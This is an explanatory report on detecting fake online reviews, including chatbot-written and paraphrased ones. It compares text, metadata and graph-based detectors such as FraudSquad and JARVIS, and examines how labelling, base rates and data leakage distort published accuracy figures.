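A seller could copy the same diner's honest review, have a chatbot reword it and post the result from an account the seller controls. Everything in the review may be true of the diner, but it is fake under American and British law because the account holder never visited the restaurant. Lee's (2026) research review, *Gen AI-Generated Fake Reviews in E-Commerce*, lists paraphrase-based "review laundering" among the threats that generative AI has made worse.

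The diner and the seller could post exactly the same words. A detector that sees only the text must give both reviews the same score, so if it is meant to find fakes, it must be wrong about one of them.

*Explainable Deep Learning Model for ChatGPT-Rephrased Fake Review Detection Using DistilBERT* (2025), the source of the baseball example, studies reworded reviews. The researchers labelled 1,000 Yelp restaurant reviews real. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rephrase genuine Yelp reviews, some from the same set and some from outside it, to make another 1,000, which they labelled fake. The reviews were 10 to 150 words long. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was 94.25% accurate after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.25% accurate when the researchers first tagged each word's part of speech and reduced words to their base forms. The 97.25% accuracy and the F1 scores are consistent with 11 mistakes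 in a test set of 400.

Reviews that a language model has reworded are harder to detect than reviews it wrote from scratch when the detector hasn't trained on reworded text. In an earlier study by Mitrović and colleagues, a DistilBERT classifier was 98% accurate on reviews that ChatGPT wrote but 79% accurate on human reviews that ChatGPT had rephrased. The accuracy of a method based on how predictable the text is fell from 84% to 69%. The 2025 result suggests that training on rephrased text can recover most of the loss, although the two studies used different reviews.

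The researchers also had Gemini rephrase 15 more Yelp reviews and Claude another 15. They report an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 95.24%. Neither number is possible with 30 test reviews, but both fit three mistakes in 60, which would be the 30 originals plus the 30 rephrased versions. If genuine reviews were the target class, as elsewhere in the study, the classifier passed all 30 originals and caught 27 of the 30 rephrased ones. With so small a sample, its true recall on reviews rephrased by these two chatbots could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

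The larger problem is that every review labelled "fake" in the study was a customer's genuine review with only the wording changed. The classifier therefore learned to separate chatbot wording from human wording, and on a real site it would flag honest diners who used a chatbot along with fraudsters. The researchers found that ChatGPT removes misspellings, writes numbers as words and makes short sentences longer, all of which a buyer with weak English might want. They also write that their tools for explaining individual decisions ensure that reviews with minor AI assistance aren't wrongly labelled, but the experiment can't support this because it has no class for honest reviews with AI help.

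### Removing all AI text, or only deceptive reviews

The case for removing all AI text rests largely on the fact that a platform can read a review but can't see what happened at the restaurant. Generating text costs almost nothing, so a site that waits for proof of deception may never catch up with fake reviews. A blanket rule is also easy to explain to reviewers, and readers may reasonably want to hear from customers in their own words.

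A ban on AI-written reviews would be hard to enforce because fraudsters can ask a chatbot for spelling mistakes or use a base model. Honest buyers who use a chatbot have no reason to hide its style, so in practice the ban would affect them more than determined fraudsters. It would also do nothing about fakes like TruHeight's, which the FTC attributes to employees.

Removing reviews that a detector flags would also hurt people who never used AI. In a 2023 study, commercial detectors wrongly flagged about half or more of the English essays written by non-native speakers. Reviews differ from essays, and detectors have changed since 2023, but a detector may still flag a review by a buyer writing in a second language, either because its unaided wording is simple or because a chatbot polished it.

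Removing only deceptive reviews avoids these harms and matches the law. But nobody can check whether millions of reviewers had the experiences they describe. Even a purchase record doesn't prove that a review is honest, because sellers refund the reviewers they recruit. A platform with this policy might therefore remove very little.

That objection is serious, but it applies to both policies. A site that bans AI text still has to find the fakes that people write, which requires evidence beyond the wording. Investigators in the Premium Home Service case used names, email addresses and customer records, and a platform holds much of the same information about its own users. For most shops, removing only deceptive reviews is the better policy. A site that values personal writing can still ban AI text, as Yelp does, but counting those removals as fraud would be misleading.

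Selective enforcement would also create a legal risk. Under the American rule, a business can't present its reviews as most or all of those it received if it has withheld some for being negative. It may withhold reviews on criteria that apply equally to positive and negative ones, such as a reasonable belief that a review is fake. A filter that removes all AI text would probably qualify, but one run only on one-star reviews probably would not, even if the detector were always right. Under similar British guidance, CMA's *Reviews*, sites should check positive and negative reviews alike and explain to users why a review might not appear.

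A text detector can still help decide which reviews to check first. If it flags a review from an account with a long history of varied purchases, the platform can leave the review up. If 30 new accounts post flagged reviews of the same kettle in one evening, the platform can hold them back while it investigates. When it removes a review, it should tell the reviewer why and offer an appeal, since a customer can use a receipt to prove a purchase but has no good way to prove that a chatbot didn't write the review.

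## Detecting fake reviews from accounts, timing and links

A fraudster who switches to a new chatbot still has to choose an account, a product, a star rating and a time to post, and large platforms already look for signs of fraud in those choices. According to Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026), the company's software checks account relationships, sign-in patterns and review history before a review appears, and it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025.

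### Simple statistics

The easiest signal to compute is a burst, an unusually large number of reviews in a short time. If a kettle normally gets two reviews a day and customers post independently of each other, the chance of nine or more on a given day is about 1 in 4,200. A shop with 10,000 such products would still have nearly 900 of these bursts a year without any fraud. Sales and holidays cause more of them, and Amazon points out that a product collecting reviews quickly may simply be great.

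A patient seller can also avoid bursts. Seven fakes spread over a month raise the kettle's expected total from 60 to 67 reviews, an increase of less than one standard deviation (7.7).

Another measure is how far an account's ratings are from other people's. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, describe its use in a 2005 paper on shilling attacks, which also counted how many products each account had rated. If an account gives five stars to three products that average 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, its average deviation is a high (1.8 + 2.0 + 2.2) / 3 = 2.0 stars. If the account also rates twelve other products within half a star of their averages, its deviation falls to at most 0.8 and it looks ordinary.

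On a new product, fake reviews can determine most of the average rating. If eight fake accounts give a lamp five stars and two honest buyers give it two stars, the average is 4.4. The fake ratings then deviate from the average by 0.6 stars and the honest ones by 2.4, so the honest buyers look more suspicious by this measure.

Account age is a weak signal too, because many honest reviewers are new and fraudsters can get old accounts. Liu and colleagues simulated fraud in which the fraudsters took over the accounts of real Amazon reviewers, favouring the most active ones. A rule against new accounts would probably have missed most of them.

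A purchase record doesn't prove that a review is genuine either. Oak and Shafiq (2021), in *The Fault in the Stars*, infiltrated an underground market for Amazon reviews and surveyed 38 agents and 36 buyers. The buyers were ordinary customers who paid for a product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got their money back through a service such as PayPal. Some said they spread these reviews out over time and wrote a few negative ones to look normal. The products seeking such reviews differed from a comparison group on the usual signals of fraud, but not by enough to build a high-precision classifier. Amazon had delisted only 0.1% of them.

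Combining weak signals helps detect fake reviews. Suppose one review in ten is fake, new accounts are three times as common among fakes as among genuine reviews, and posting in a burst is four times as common. The odds that a review with both signals is fake are 1/9 × 3 × 4, or about 1.3, which is a 57% chance. But this calculation assumes that the two signals are independent among honest reviewers. A discount campaign can bring in many new customers on the same day, and the true chance would then be lower.

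### Products that share reviewers

Sellers who buy reviews draw on far fewer people than sellers who don't. Suppose two products have 50 reviewers each. If the reviewers come at random from a million customers, the products will share 50 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.0025 reviewers on average. If they come at random from 1,000 paid reviewers, the products will share 2.5 on average. This overlap can appear even when each review and account looks normal on its own.

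He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, had assistants pick random products from private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. They collected about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020 and compared them with 2,714 competing products from Amazon's search results. The Facebook groups let the researchers observe sellers trying to buy fake reviews, whereas most research has to guess which reviews are fake.

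They then built a network of products, linking two products if they shared a reviewer. One of the most useful measures was the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. For example, if a kettle shares reviewers with a lamp, a tent and a suitcase, and two of the three pairs among those neighbours also share reviewers, the kettle's coefficient is 2/3.

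The researchers trained one classifier for each kind of evidence and tested it on products that were not in its training data. The metadata include the number of reviews, the average rating and the time between reviews.

| Evidence | AUC | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 80% | 16% |
| Metadata | 0.874 | 75% | 14% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 56% | 7% |
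| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 21% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were the best evidence, but only by a small margin. The reviews predate ChatGPT, and their wording would presumably be less useful now that sellers can generate varied text with a chatbot. Shared reviewers may also have seemed more useful here than they would elsewhere, because all the review buyers in the sample advertised in the same kind of Facebook group.

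False alarms remain a problem. If sellers bought reviews for one product in ten, only 44% of the products the full classifier flagged would be real cases. Instead of banning suspected sellers, He and colleagues suggest showing their products lower in search results. This avoids ruining a wrongly accused seller and gives sellers less reason to buy fake reviews for a rival in the hope of getting it banned.

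The researchers also tried the method without labels on 65,000 home and kitchen products. They sorted the products into 20 groups by metadata and network measures, and two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected review buyers. But their own classifier, which uses the same measures, had identified the suspects, so the result is not independent confirmation.

Network evidence is weakest for new products because few reviewers link them to other products. In *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that fake groups can dominate a product's first reviews, and that organised groups may review the same product at different times to avoid a burst of reviews. Their detector updates the network as reviews arrive and scores each node on how varied its neighbours are and how much the network around it repeats the same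 pattern. The first measure is useful because a reviewer tied to a few specific products may be part of a group. The detector reached accuracies of up to 89.8% on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu.

### How FraudSquad works

FraudSquad, Liu and colleagues' detector for AI-written fake reviews, combines links with text. Each node in its graph is a review, not a product or a user. It links two reviews if they are by the same user, give the same product the same star rating, or were posted about the same product in the same month. The Amazon data produced about 4.1 million links.

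These links can make a group of fakes stand out. Suppose a poorly rated lamp has one genuine five-star review and a seller adds five fake ones. Each fake is then linked by product and rating to the four other fakes and the one genuine review. If the seller instead added five fakes to a popular kettle with 400 genuine five-star reviews, each would be linked to four fakes and 400 genuine reviews, and would be much harder to pick out.

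Before using the links, FraudSquad has BERT turn each review's text into a list of numbers. It adds a second list that represents the review's label, which is "normal", "fraud" or "unknown". During training, it marks the reviews it is currently learning from as unknown so that it can't copy their labels. It can still use the labels of neighbouring reviews, so a known fake makes it more likely to classify the reviews linked to it as fake.

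Each review then collects information from its neighbours by a method called attention. The network computes a matching score between the review and each neighbour and turns the scores into weights:

weight of a neighbour = e^(its score) / (sum of e^score over all neighbours)

With three neighbours whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the neighbours' lists have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 at the same position, the weighted average is 0.80. FraudSquad does this three times in parallel with different learned scores, so the weights can reflect different features of the neighbours.

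A gate then decides how far to trust the neighbours:

new value = gate × own value + (1 − gate) × neighbours' value

If the review's own value is 0.2, its neighbours' value is 0.80 and the gate is 0.25, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. The network computes the gate from the review's own numbers, the neighbours' numbers and the difference between them, so it can rely more on the text for one review and more on the neighbours for another.

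FraudSquad repeats the attention and the gate once, which brings in information from reviews two links away. A small final network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Because a platform's staff can check only so many reviews, Liu and colleagues flagged a fixed share of reviews with the highest scores, rather than every review above a fixed threshold.

### What the FraudSquad tests measured

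The three Amazon datasets share the same 86,758 reviews from 2022, which the researchers treated as genuine. Each also contains about 2,500 fakes written by a different language model. The other two datasets contain human-written fakes. One consists of Yelp hotel reviews labeled by Yelp's own filter, and the other of paid promotion on a Chinese question-and-answer site.

| Dataset | Reviews or answers | Fake | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
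|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, fakes by Qwen2 | 89,192 | 2.8% | 3% | 92.4% | 99.0% |
| Amazon, fakes by Llama 3 | 89,186 | 2.8% | 3% | 91.0% | 97.8% |
| Amazon, fakes by a DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | 89,197 | 2.8% | 3% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Yelp | 5,854 | 13.3% | 15% | 33.7% | 38.0% |
| Chinese questions and answers | 133,317 | 34.2% | 30% | 99.9% | 87.7% |

FraudSquad's results on the Amazon data are close to perfect. It flagged 3% of the reviews and only 2.8% were fake, so its precision could not have exceeded about 93%. On the Qwen2 data, it caught about 2,225 of 2,250 fakes in the test set and wrongly flagged fewer than 200 of roughly 78,000 other reviews.

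Liu and colleagues trained on only 1% of the labels, about 890 reviews, about 25 of them fake. They set aside another 9% for validation, which usually means using those labels to choose the best version of a model during training. If they did this, a shop would need about 8,900 labelled reviews to repeat the result.

On Yelp, about two-thirds of the reviews FraudSquad flagged were labelled genuine, and it missed 62% of the fakes. Its precision was still about two and a half times that of flagging at random. These results don't prove that FraudSquad fails on human-written fakes, because the 1% training sample had only about 59 reviews, perhaps eight of them fake, and Yelp's filter is not fully reliable at identifying fakes. FraudSquad also did extremely well on the Chinese site, where Liu and colleagues suggest the fraud followed clearer patterns.

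The Amazon tests don't show how well FraudSquad detects fakes from a language model whose text it wasn't trained on, because in each dataset the same model wrote the fakes for training and testing, with the same prompt. All three datasets contain the same genuine reviews, so training on Llama's fakes and testing on Qwen's would have been a simple way to find out.

The accounts also followed a fixed pattern. Each hijacked account posted two five-star reviews, at a random hour within five days of the target product's first real review. The targets were products with low ratings and few reviews. Honest five-star reviews rarely follow this pattern, so a graph detector could learn the simulation's rules instead of how fraud works. It is unclear from the description whether both of an account's fakes went to the same product. If they did, the two reviews would share a user, a product and a rating,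 a combination that few honest customers produce.

The posting pattern alone was probably not enough to identify the fakes. Four other graph detectors, which used hand-defined features instead of BERT embeddings, had precisions between 22% and 78% on the Amazon datasets. FraudSquad still did reasonably well on those datasets without its graph, and removing the graph reduced its performance more on the human-written fakes. Its success on Amazon therefore probably came largely from recognising the wording of a familiar generator, which is the ability most likely to fail when the generator changes.

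A useful follow-up would vary the generator and the posting pattern separately. If the detector's score fell only when the generator changed, the weakness would be in how it handles text. If the score fell when the fake reviews were posted over three months instead of five days, the detector would have been relying on the simulation's posting schedule.

### Judging a review by similar cases

A platform can also look for past reviews that resemble a suspicious one and check whether the same people are behind them. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the Chinese online shop JD.com. It needs no training on labelled fakes and looks for all deceptive reviews, not only AI-written ones.

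JARVIS starts by finding the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days. Half of the similarity score is based on meaning, taken from the text and photos, and half on the words used. Two reviews that make the same points in different words might score 0.9 for meaning and 0.1 for words, which gives 0.5 overall. Comparing meaning matters for AI-written fakes because chatbots rarely repeat themselves word for word. When Liu and colleagues compared the generated reviews of each product using BLEU, a measure of shared phrasing from 0 to 1, the average was between 0.03 and 0.10.

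Next, JARVIS looks up the user, device, internet address and product behind each of these reviews and adds other reviews connected to them within a limited time. A language model, Qwen3, then uses the reviews and their connections to check whether the shared devices or addresses suggest collusion and whether the reviews are unnaturally alike. It writes out its evidence and a risk level. High-risk cases lead to automatic action, and JD's staff check medium-risk ones.

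Lu and colleagues compared JARVIS with other methods, including FraudSquad and the shared-reviewer method, on a collection of 300,000 JD reviews. They trained the other methods on part of the data.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FraudSquad | 68.6% | 60.1% |
| Shared reviewers (He and colleagues) | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| JD's existing system | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| JARVIS | 98.8% | 90.1% |

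FraudSquad's scores here are far below its scores on the simulated Amazon data. This is the best available evidence that those results don't carry over to a real shop, although JD's engineers had less reason to tune FraudSquad than their own method. They also don't report the share of deceptive reviews in the test data, which affects precision, or how they determined which reviews were deceptive.

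Removing the users, devices and addresses from JARVIS hurt its performance more than removing the similar reviews. That fits the idea that account evidence is harder to fake than text. In live use, JARVIS found 27% more deceptive reviews than the existing system and cut the time for manual checks by 75%. JD receives more than 1.5 million new reviews a day, so it runs JARVIS only when review statistics look abnormal or when staff ask for a check. People in the same household or office can innocently share an internet address, so the written evidence also gives staff a chance to catch mistakes.

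Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, also look up similar cases, but they compare only text. A RoBERTa classifier scores each review, and a score below 0.3 or above 0.7 determines the result. Otherwise, the system finds the 20 most similar texts among 768,683 Yelp reviews labelled by Yelp's filter. It then gives a version of Llama 3.1 the three closest texts and the share of the 20 that are labelled fake, and uses that model's decision.

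In a test on hotel reviews, about one in ten was fake. The reported scores fit a test set of 1,200 reviews, 132 of them fake, and imply these counts:

| | Classifier alone | With similar cases and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 132 | 81 | 44 |
| Genuine reviews wrongly flagged, out of 1,068 | 299 | 81 |

Looking up similar cases removed most of the false alarms but also nearly half of the correct detections. Precision rose from 21% to 35%, recall fell from 61% to 33%, and F1 did not change significantly. A platform might get the same tradeoff by raising the classifier's threshold, but Kostin and colleagues say they did not test this.

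The retrieved cases may push Llama towards a verdict of "genuine". Only 14% of the reviews in the Yelp collection are labelled fake, so 20 picked at random would include about three fakes. In one example, the system was uncertain about a book review and retrieved the 20 nearest cases from this collection, which covers hotels and restaurants. None of them was fake. Llama correctly judged the book review genuine, but hotel and restaurant reviews are weak evidence of whether a book review is honest.

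The system also had trouble with machine writing it hadn't been trained on. It reached an F1 of only 0.54 on reviews that Salminen and colleagues generated with older language models, and 0.90 after further training on 2,264 reviews from the same collection. Even with similar cases, the system still needed examples of the new text, presumably because it had no information about accounts, devices or purchases.

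### When a language model invents the account's history

A language model can invent a person with consistent tastes and write a whole history of ratings and reviews to match, as shilling research has shown with simulated customers. Each account may then pass checks on rating deviation, profile length and writing style.

Swarup and colleagues tested detectors on fake profiles of this kind in four datasets of film, shop and business ratings. The average F1 was 0.675 for a detector based on rating statistics, 0.705 for one based on shared products and 0.716 for one based on text. Their own detector, TH-GNN, which combines a network of users, reviews and products with the review text and the timing of each account's posts, reached 0.825.

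TH-GNN represents timing as the logarithm of the gaps between an account's reviews. A gap of an hour becomes 8.2 and a gap of 30 days becomes 14.8, so a few very long gaps don't outweigh the rest. Across all five kinds of attack, removing timing lowered F1 from 0.872 to 0.821, more than removing the text (0.839) or replacing the network with a simpler one (0.830). But removing the text hurt detection much more for profiles written by a language model than for a kind of attack that produces only ratings.

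The reported figures are inconsistent. The researchers added at most five fake accounts per 100 genuine ones. For the language model's profiles, they report that TH-GNN caught 83% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.4% of genuine accounts. At that ratio, fewer than half of its flags would be correct and F1 could be at most about 0.61. The test set may have contained a larger share of fakes than described. The simulation also set the fake accounts' timing, and the researchers leave attackers who deliberately vary it for future work. The result is therefore weak evidence that timing will expose real accounts run by language models.

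A language model can generate a plausible history for a reviewer, but a purchase still requires a real payment. *How fake customer reviews do and don't work* reports that sellers who recruit through Facebook groups refund the product's price, taxes and fees, and that some add a commission of $5 to $10. Suppose a kettle sells for $30, costs $10 to make and deliver, and the shop keeps $4.50 of each sale. The seller receives $25.50 from the shop and pays the reviewer $30, plus $2.40 in tax, a $1 payment fee and a $7 commission. Including the $10 for the kettle, the review costs the seller about $25.

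A seller who controls the accounts and has a chatbot write the reviews saves the commission and the payment fee, but each review still costs about $17. The seller also needs payment cards, delivery addresses and devices for the accounts. Reusing them creates links that a system like JARVIS can find, and avoiding reuse takes more money and effort.

Reviews that don't require a purchase are much cheaper. In a survey for *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018), people who sold app reviews through Facebook groups charged an average of $1.30 per review. One of the 14 fraudsters surveyed controlled more than 100 accounts. Accounts cost even less to create. Fraudsters can pay someone to pass the text-message check that a new account requires, and the average price for an Amazon account was $0.12, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across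 hundreds of online platforms*.

At that price, verifying 10,000 accounts costs $1,200. Two products with 50 reviewers each from this pool would share only 0.25 reviewers on average, so the overlap that exposes small groups of paid reviewers would nearly disappear. The accounts would still need internet addresses and devices, and the cheapest verifications often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time.

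A platform can raise the cost of a fake review from cents to dollars by giving reviews without a recorded purchase little or no weight in its ratings and recommendations. This policy also reduces the influence of honest reviews from people who bought the product elsewhere or received it as a gift. It doesn't stop sellers who are willing to refund reviewers' purchases, which costs them more than the text does.

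## Measuring detectors where the true labels are unknown

FraudSquad caught 96% to 99% of the fakes in its simulated Amazon data, 60% in JD's collection and 38% in the Yelp data. A platform that installed it could not tell which of these figures to expect. Published scores depend on who labeled the reviews, how common fakes were in the test, and how closely the test data resembled the training data. A live platform usually differs from the test in all three, and it lacks the true labels needed to calculate its own score.

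### Where the labels come from

Most labels in fake-review research come from four sources, which count different things as fake.

| Source of labels | What counts as fake | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A platform's own filter | Reviews that the platform's software rejects | Fakes that get past the filter, and honest reviews that it rejects |
| Paid writers | Reviews that researchers paid people to invent | The accounts, timing and habits of real fraudsters |
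| Generated text | Everything that a chosen language model wrote | Fakes by people or other models, and honest reviews written with AI help |
| Products seen recruiting reviewers | Products whose sellers advertised for paid reviewers | Sellers who recruit elsewhere, and which of a product's reviews are fake |

Researchers often use Yelp's filter for labels because Yelp, unlike many other platforms, lets the public see the reviews it rejects. *Reviews in motion* (Amos, Maio and Mittal, 2022) lists the four reasons Yelp gives for not recommending a review: conflict of interest, solicitation, unreliability and lack of usefulness. An honest but unhelpful review can therefore get the same label as a bought one.

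Yelp also reclassifies reviews. Amos and colleagues collected the same businesses' reviews repeatedly and found that 0.54% had changed class after four months in one dataset and 8.69% after eight years in another. Some reviews changed class up to five times in eleven months, so the changes can't all be corrections. One business went from 3.5 to 4.5 stars without receiving a new review.

Removals by Yelp's staff also vary from year to year. Yelp reports that they took down 3% of the reviews contributed in 2024 and 11% of those contributed in 2025. The 11% includes reviews that disappeared when Yelp closed the reviewers' accounts, and Yelp closed more than twice as many accounts in 2025 as in 2024, mainly because of scams involving fake airline phone support. A detector trained on the 2025 removals might partly learn to recognise phone scams.

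Even a perfect detector could score badly against a filter's labels. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 reviews are fake, and the filter rejects 3,000 of the fakes along with 9,500 genuine reviews. Measured against the filter's labels, a detector that flags exactly the 5,000 fakes would have a precision of 3,000 / 5,000, or 60%, and a recall of 3,000 / 12,500, or 24%. A detector that made the same decisions as the filter, including its mistakes, would score 100% on both. FraudSquad's recall of 38% on Yelp's labels could therefore be higher or lower than the share of fake reviews it actually finds.

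Researchers can be sure that reviews are fake if they pay people to write them. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid 400 people a dollar each to imagine they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a positive review as if they were guests. The researchers compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. A classifier that used word counts and psychological word categories was nearly 90% accurate, while three students who read a sample were right 53% to 62% of the time.

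The labels on the genuine half of that collection are less certain. To reduce the risk of including fakes, Ott and colleagues dropped reviews by first-time TripAdvisor reviewers, so this half contains only reviews by people who had posted before.

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, applied the same kind of classifier to Yelp's hotel reviews, and accuracy fell from about 89% to 68%. By their measure, the paid fakes differed from genuine reviews in word use more than twice as much as Yelp's rejected reviews differed from its accepted ones. They suggest that real fraudsters take more care to sound like customers. Another possible explanation is that Yelp rejected many honest reviews.

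Features of the reviewers' behaviour predicted Yelp's filtering decisions with 86% accuracy. This suggests that the filter relies on behaviour, but it doesn't show that the filter identifies fake reviews correctly.

Paid fakes may also be easy to detect because they come from a different source than the genuine reviews. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021) measured this effect in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*. They had 1,169 people review smartphones. Owners wrote either an honest review or one that contradicted their real opinion, and other participants reviewed phones they didn't own. The researchers then added Amazon reviews with the same star ratings, mostly of the same phones or brands, and treated them as truthful. The ranges in the table cover separate tests on positive and negative reviews.

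| How the fake reviews differed from the truthful ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only in being untruthful | 60–70% |
| Also in whether the writer owned the phone | 66–74% |
| Also in where the reviews came from | 84–87% |
| In all three ways | 88% |

Drawing the fake and genuine reviews from different sources raised accuracy by roughly 20 points. Much of detectors' success on paid writers' hotel reviews may therefore come from distinguishing TripAdvisor users from crowd workers.

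Generated text has the same weakness, because the fakes come from a language model and the genuine reviews from a shop. Using it as the fake examples also equates machine writing with fraud. Liu and colleagues write that they consider AI-written reviews spam only when controlled accounts post them in a coordinated way. But every review they generated for their simulated data is spam, so the test can't show how FraudSquad would treat a review from an honest buyer who used a chatbot.

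Products whose sellers were seen recruiting reviewers are the closest of the four to real fraud, but the label applies to the product, not to each review. If a seller bought 20 of a kettle's 100 reviews, labelling all 100 as fake would mislabel 80 of them. He et al. avoid this by judging products instead of reviews. Their comparison group, competing products from the search results, may still include some whose sellers bought reviews elsewhere.

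*Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* (2017) describes a stricter rule. A review is labeled deceptive only if the researchers had identified its author as a deceptive reviewer and had seen its product in a recruitment task, and authentic only if they had linked neither the author nor the product to deception. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out harder cases that a platform also has to judge, such as a paid reviewer's post about a lamp she bought for herself or an unconnected customer's post about a product with paid reviews.

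Researchers can also use recruitment data to check a detector that was built without it. The method in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) uses only public data. Of its 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that had appeared in Facebook recruitment groups. The other 13 may not be mistakes, since their sellers may have recruited elsewhere. The method also found 92.2% of the reviewers whom the researchers had independently seen being recruited, but this is weak evidence of how well it finds reviewers who work through channels that nobody was watching.

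None of the four sources provides reviews that were posted by fraudsters and are also known to be AI-written. Recruited reviews are real fraud, but outsiders can't tell which reviewers used a chatbot. No fraudster posted the generated reviews, although they are certainly machine-written.

### Precision when fakes are rare

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 reviews, of which 50,000 (5%) are AI-written fakes and the rest are genuine. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. For comparison, Turnitin, which sells a detector for student work, reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*.

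The detector catches 45,000 fakes and wrongly flags 9,500 genuine reviews, so its precision is 45,000 / 54,500, or 83%. On a balanced test set, its precision would be 99%. Now suppose half of the fakes come from an unseen generator, and the detector catches only 30% of those.

| | Familiar generators only | Half from an unseen generator |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| Fakes missed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
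| Genuine reviews flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Total flagged | 54,500 | 39,500 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 83% | 76% |

The number of missed fakes has quadrupled, but staff who check only flagged reviews would see a modest fall in precision, from 83% to 76%. They could easily misread this fall, because the detector would also flag about 40,000 reviews with 76% precision if every fake still came from a familiar generator and the share of fakes had fallen from 5% to 3.4%. Staff therefore can't tell from flagged reviews alone whether fraud has fallen by a third or the detector is missing more fakes.

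Counts of removed reviews have the same limitation, including the nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews that Yelp says its systems filtered out in 2025.

Staff could check unflagged reviews instead. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 5 fakes if all the generators are familiar and about 21 if half the fakes come from the unseen generator. But people do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews from their text, so staff would have to examine the accounts, devices and purchases behind all 1,000.

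Nobody knows the true share of fake reviews either. Amos and colleagues cite estimates of 2% to 6% across six platforms, from *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012), and others of 50% to 70%. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 65% if 2% of reviews were fake and 99% if half were.

Mukherjee and colleagues' results on Yelp hotel reviews show how much F1 depends on the share of fakes in the test data. On balanced sets, one of their text classifiers had an F1 of 69%, with 61% precision and 80% recall, which implies that it wrongly flagged about half of the genuine reviews. Yelp had rejected 14% of the hotel reviews in the full data, and at that share the same error rates give an F1 of about 33%. The researchers reported 32% on the natural mix, so the change in the share of fakes explains nearly the whole drop.

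*Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection* cites an earlier detector with an AUC of 0.96 on balanced data and 0.77 on unbalanced data. AUC doesn't depend on how common fakes are, so a different share of fakes in the test data would not by itself explain the drop. The unbalanced data may have included genuine reviews that were harder to tell from fakes, or the detector may have learned less from unbalanced training data.

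Liu and colleagues used the approximate share of fakes in each dataset to decide how many reviews to flag, but a shop would have to guess that share. If it flagged 3% of reviews when 5% were fake, it would catch only 60% of the fakes even with a perfect ranking.

### Overlap between training and test data

A random split into training and test sets treats reviews as independent, although many share a user, a product or a campaign. If a seller buys five fakes and 80% of all reviews go into training, the chance is 99.8% that a fake in the test set has at least one of the other four in the training data. The detector may then catch it by its resemblance to those in training, which wouldn't help against a new campaign.

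Multiple reviews by the same user cause the same problem. Amos and colleagues found that Yelp seems to classify mostly by author, so one person's reviews tend to share a label. A detector trained on nine rejected reviews by one person can label a tenth correctly just by recognising the author.

Graph detectors can learn from the test reviews. Liu and colleagues put all the reviews in one graph and hid the labels of the 90% they used for testing, so FraudSquad could still use those reviews' text and links during training. FraudSquad also links reviews of the same product from the same month, so a review posted on the 3rd can have a link to one posted on the 28th. A shop that checks reviews as they arrive wouldn't have that link yet. It could wait until the end of the month, but the fakes would influence recommendations in the meantime.

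He and colleagues kept the test products' labels out of training but calculated the network measures from all the products together. This suits a platform checking its existing catalogue, but it gives less evidence of how well the detector would work on newly listed products.

Financial fraud researchers have started to avoid this kind of leakage. In tests on Bitcoin transactions, *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) identifies training on the whole graph as one of the two main leaks in earlier work on the same data. The researchers trained only on the part of the graph from periods 1 to 34 and tested on periods 35 to 49.

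Performance can fall over time even without leakage. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) describes a classifier whose features used no future data. Its AUC was 0.977 in the seven periods just after the training data and 0.853 in later periods. Average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. The share of illicit transactions also fell, from 8.6% to 4.6%, which would lower average precision even for an equally good classifier but can't explain the fall in AUC. Fraudulent reviews may not change at the same speed as financial fraud, but a detector tested on last month's reviews will probably do worse on next year's.

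Tests of recommenders can be unreliable too. According to *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), when a test lets recommenders learn from interactions that happened after the ones they have to predict, their ranking depends on how much future data leaks. A shop that uses such a test to measure the harm from fake reviews might choose the wrong recommender as well as misjudge the detector.

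### Old human reviews

Many collections use human reviews from before 2018 to keep out AI text. But newer reviews also differ from these because products have changed, more people may write on phones, and shops have redesigned their review forms. A detector can therefore get a high score by learning to tell older reviews from newer ones.

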